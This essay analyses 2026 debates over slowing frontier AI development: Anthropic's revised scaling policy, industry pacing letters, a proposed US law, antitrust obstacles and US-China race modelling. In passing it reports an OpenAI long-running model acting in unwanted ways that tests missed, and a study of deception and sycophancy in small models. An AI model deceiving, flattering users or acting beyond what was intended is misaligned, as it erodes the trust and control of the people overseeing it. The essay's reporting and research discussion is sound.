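In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. Defenders of that decision argue that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason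 not to declare a model dangerous (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to move faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

METR's findings support what the statement said about speed. Anthropic is using AI to accelerate its own research and is doing so faster than its public report suggested. Amodei announced the delay in pretraining 12 days after the statement appeared. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the criticism contributed to the delay.

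Some of the critics have worked at these companies. Jacob Coxon had been at both OpenAI and Anthropic. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in the autumn of 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. People who resign in protest are not representative of staff, but Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of what OpenAI did before each release.

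Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies needed to use the time to build serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing". He said this two weeks after OpenAI announced its new monitoring. A company can slow down for weeks and be no safer if it uses the time badly.

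### Would more time make AI safer?

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought that year's models were too weak to be worth studying. He writes in the September essay that using them to investigate the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He expects an extra year or two of alignment work to make a large difference with today's models.

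His argument about 2023 applies only to alignment research. Governments could still have used more time then to write laws and train inspectors, and companies could have used it to make their networks more secure. Amodei now counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down, and that benefit didn't depend on stronger models.

There is good evidence that researchers learn things from frontier models that they can't learn from weaker ones. In July OpenAI let some staff use a model it had trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

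AI companies sometimes treat this as a reason to stay at the frontier. It is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the strongest models, but a weaker one for building the next model quickly. OpenAI learned from its long-running model by pausing it and studying what had gone wrong. Amodei calls today's models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. If he is right, researchers could keep learning from them for a long time. A company that reached a comparable model a few months after its competitors could also learn much the same things, although by then its competitors might already have made the mistakes.

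A halt can interrupt safety research as well as capability research. When OpenAI shut down insecure runs, it also had to delay some safety work, which it moved to its new, more secure systems first. Anthropic avoids the problem by exempting safety and security research from its 14-day wait.

AI may be able to do some of the safety work, which would make each week of delay more valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

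The main limit, stated in the title, is that researchers already knew about these failures and could measure them, so the agents could try many ideas and see which ones worked. Nobody had a way to measure what the agents at OpenAI did in July, because nobody had expected it. Methods that work on small models may also fail on much larger ones.

AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two did about as well as guessing and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse.

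This difference matters because capability research has many measurable goals, such as benchmark scores, and METR found that AI is already speeding up that kind of task. If the hardest parts of safety research depend on human judgement, they won't speed up as much. Safety researchers would then have less time to keep up with each year's worth of capability progress. That is a reason to slow capability research, and it becomes stronger as AI gets better at helping with that research.

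Nobody has measured how fast alignment improves with time, so any estimate of how much safety a given delay would add is still largely a guess. Amodei's claim about a year or two is a judgement from someone who leads one of the companies involved. One company's lead over its nearest US rival is only weeks, or a few months at most, so Anthropic couldn't gain a year even by using up its whole lead.

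The US leaders have a larger lead as a group. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the worked model, if they all stopped, a follower that could sustain half their former pace would pass them after about 8 to 17 months. If they halved their speed instead, they would take two years to make one year's progress at the current pace. That would give them the extra year, and the same follower would draw almost level without passing them. Getting the delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk therefore requires several companies to slow down at the same time.

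## Slowing on conditions, by agreement or by law

The reply is aimed at a developer or country that slows down while everyone else carries on. Most proposals from AI companies in 2026 were instead offers to slow down if their competitors did, or calls for an agreement or law that would cover several developers at once.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used to require safeguards matched to a model's level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause training and deployment until they were. The company wrote detailed safeguards for the lower levels and left those for the higher levels largely undefined.

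This promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe. The second allowed it as soon as a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI notes that the exception was in a footnote, that many people thought the pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

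Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause. Anthropic's main reason was the reply itself, but it gave others in a post explaining the change (Anthropic, 2026). It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory trials finished, stronger models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped.

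Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND has said that its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". This difficulty is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because if nobody can protect a model from theft by a foreign state, that is a reason not to build it, unless one accepts the reply's claim that someone worse would build it anyway.

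The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans include keeping records of all its important development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own. It does promise to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

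Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
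- **All its close competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic is ahead, it has promised to use its lead for safety. But neither promise applies to a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the reply describes. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

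Anthropic's old policy already had an exception, so critics are not quite right to say that an unconditional promise became a conditional one. The main change was to the default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic often can't tell how careful its competitors are. In that case, the old rule required it to stop, while the new one lets it continue.

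GovAI also argues that a pause would have been a convincing sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. If the company reported that the risk was unacceptable but carried on, that would not have the same effect. Even so, GovAI came to view the change more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and GovAI preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the policy's history supports some of that doubt, since by July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions in less than three years.

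The new policy makes the reply harder to use carelessly. If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it must explain its decision in more detail. Its risk report has to cover how its competitors compare, the benefits of advancing the frontier, and what the company has done to get governments to act. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

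### From a petition to a draft law

If every leading developer promised to slow down when the others did, and each could check on the rest, they could all slow without any of them losing its place. Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, saying it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that the developers would need to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

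The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case it became necessary, so people could sign without believing that it already was. Some signers went further. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

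In September, Amodei argued that it was time to start. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, as Anthropic has committed to doing.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
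3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

In his November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for a US law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even training, that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two principles would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

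That limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants to prevent each AI from building its successor without people taking part in the process or understanding it. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that if the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining sets dangerous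 abilities back by only two or three days, because its other research continues. If that is right, the pretraining delay matters less than Anthropic's 14-day wait would if the company kept it up.

A wait of this size probably wouldn't end the US lead. Suppose US developers would reach some milestone in a year, and the wait adds four months. In the worked model, their average speed falls by a quarter, from 24 points a year to 18. A follower with *a* = 12 would be about 4.5 points behind when the US developers reached the milestone, down from 8 at the start.

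### Why a group can slow more than one company

A developer that slows down keeps its lead only as long as it stays ahead of the strongest developer that doesn't. The more developers an agreement or law covers, the weaker the strongest developer outside it will be.

| Who slows | Strongest developer left out | Room to slow and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI or Google | Weeks at most |
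| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta, SpaceX or Moonshot | More, though it is unclear how much |
| All US developers | Probably Moonshot | To about half speed, if *a* = 12 |
| US and Chinese developers | Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral | Much more, if everyone complies |

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, an agreement between teams can make disaster much less likely. In the earlier example with three teams, the leader was only 0.1 ahead of the second team, so it could set its safety level at only 0.17, and the chance of disaster was 83 percent. If the second team agrees not to compete, the leader's closest rival is the third team, which is 0.5 behind. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls to 17 percent.

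But the second team would be tempted to cheat. Keeping its promise gives it a payoff of 0.83 × 0.4, or 0.33, and it could more than double that by breaking the promise and winning with a safety level just under 0.73. An agreement among close competitors therefore needs a way to detect cheating and penalize it.

### The legal obstacle

Such enforcement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they normally rule agreements to limit output illegal without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well treat it as a limit on output.

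Felstead shows that the legal risk grows as a pause becomes more effective. The risk is low if each company decides for itself to stop, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract to pause together. It falls in between if each company separately hires the same auditor to test models and trigger pauses. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an agreement in restraint of trade.

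The companies might not be able to defend themselves by pointing to safety. When engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

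In September 2026 four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

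AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He may well be right about sharing research or tests, but an agreement to delay products is the hardest kind to defend.

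A law would avoid most of the problem. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would be following the law instead of an agreement with one another, and the government could punish any company that cheated. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. Amodei therefore put his plan on stronger legal ground when he moved from coordination in September to legislation in November. In doing so, he also partly answered GovAI's complaint in the spring that Anthropic blamed a collective problem but did too little to get the regulation that could solve it.

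### Slowing in the US alone

The reply is strongest here because a US law cannot bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Leavy, who called Amodei's September plan a gift to China, argues that it threatens both ways to win the AI race: publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and reaching superintelligence first. He says China is already ahead on open-weight models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. He thinks tests before release and a requirement that someone be able to withdraw a model would keep US companies from competing.

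His point about open-weight models is an objection to rules on releases. A law could slow work at the frontier and still let US companies publish weaker models. His point about superintelligence is a version of the reply, and whether it holds depends on how much the US slows. In the worked model, China would reach superintelligence first only if US developers slowed below China's self-sustained rate for long enough that China overtook them.

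*America First* argues the opposite, that Chinese developers might slow too. The author doubts that a treaty would come in time, citing the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly international bodies can work. The US acting alone might achieve nearly as much, and much sooner, but only if followers depend heavily on US models, and nobody has measured how much they do.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what leading in AI means: in which abilities, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model brings military domination when factories, energy, alliances and supplies also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the US would still control it.

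These questions are hardest to answer for people who oppose even a mild slowdown. If the US halved its speed and its lead fell from four months to two, they would need to say what the US could have done with the other two months. Someone who opposes stopping for years has an easier answer, because a lead of several years would probably matter in a war, however one defined the lead.

The case for slowing in the US alone also weakens if making AI safe takes a long time. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the US lead. Suppose a dangerous level is 24 points away and US developers slow to 6 points a year, to reach it in four years instead of one. A Chinese follower with *a* = 12 would pass them after about nine months and reach the dangerous level first, after about 2.4 years. The world would gain 1.4 years instead of three. Opponents of a long, deep slowdown by the US alone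 are right to expect this, unless followers would make much less progress on their own.

### Bringing in China

Lifland would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing. In the worked model, US developers could stop for about five months before a follower with *a* = 12 passed them. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, though the US could extend its lead by restricting chips.

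Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the US to keep its export controls while working with China on safety. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Export controls give the US more room to slow if talks fail, because a follower with fewer chips improves more slowly on its own. But they may make China less willing to agree to a slowdown. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already warned against "new historical injustices" in AI, and they could see a slowdown combined with export controls as a plan to keep China in second place.

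If China joined and kept its word, the reply would no longer apply to the countries most likely to take the lead. The main worry would then be cheating, which is more dangerous the more everyone else slows. If both countries agreed to halve their speed and China secretly continued at full speed, a follower with *a* = 12 would almost catch up with the US but would not pass it. If both agreed to stop, the same follower would pass the US after about five and a half months. A mild agreement could therefore work even if inspectors never found the cheating, while a complete halt would require them to find a secret project within a few months.

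### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that they are the frontier and that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed requiring government approval for models, arguing that companies are already liable for harm their products cause.

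The companies answer that if one of them slows down, the others will keep racing. In their letter, the employees blame competitive pressure, and Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pause. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that liability is not enough and that he wants regulation as well.

Sacks is right that no company needs permission to slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose delays in 2026, and neither had lost its place near the top by the end of November. Competition therefore doesn't excuse a company from precautions that delay it by only days or weeks. But his suggestion that they "agree" not to build superintelligence is much harder to follow. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, and the consumers' lawsuit became public within about a week of his post. He also opposed both an exemption and an approval system,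 two of the ways to make such an agreement lawful.

Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down voluntarily also conflicts with what others in the administration say. Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by declaring that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent has said that the US can't pause because China won't. If they are right, even a voluntary slowdown would help China.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that a court can trace to them and that they can afford to pay for. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has and the victims may not be able to sue. It would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese company whose model anyone can download. Sacks may think catastrophes are too unlikely to plan for. In an interview, he said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to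 AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

When Amodei published his proposals for a law, Sacks called them regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026), meaning that the leading companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. The companies would gain from a joint slowdown, because they could earn money from their existing models for longer, spend less on new ones and worry less about being overtaken. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says that the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

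The charge is most convincing against a broad antitrust exemption, which would let the companies decide among themselves how fast to go. It fits the November proposals less well. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want obeying the new law to protect companies from lawsuits. Companies seeking favourable rules usually ask for the opposite. The proposals would also let the government block Anthropic's own training.

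Much would depend on details that Amodei's outline leaves open, such as which models have to wait before they can help with research. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would mainly slow the leaders and help their challengers catch up. If it applied to any model much better than its developer's last one, it would slow the challengers too, and Sacks's charge would be harder to dismiss.
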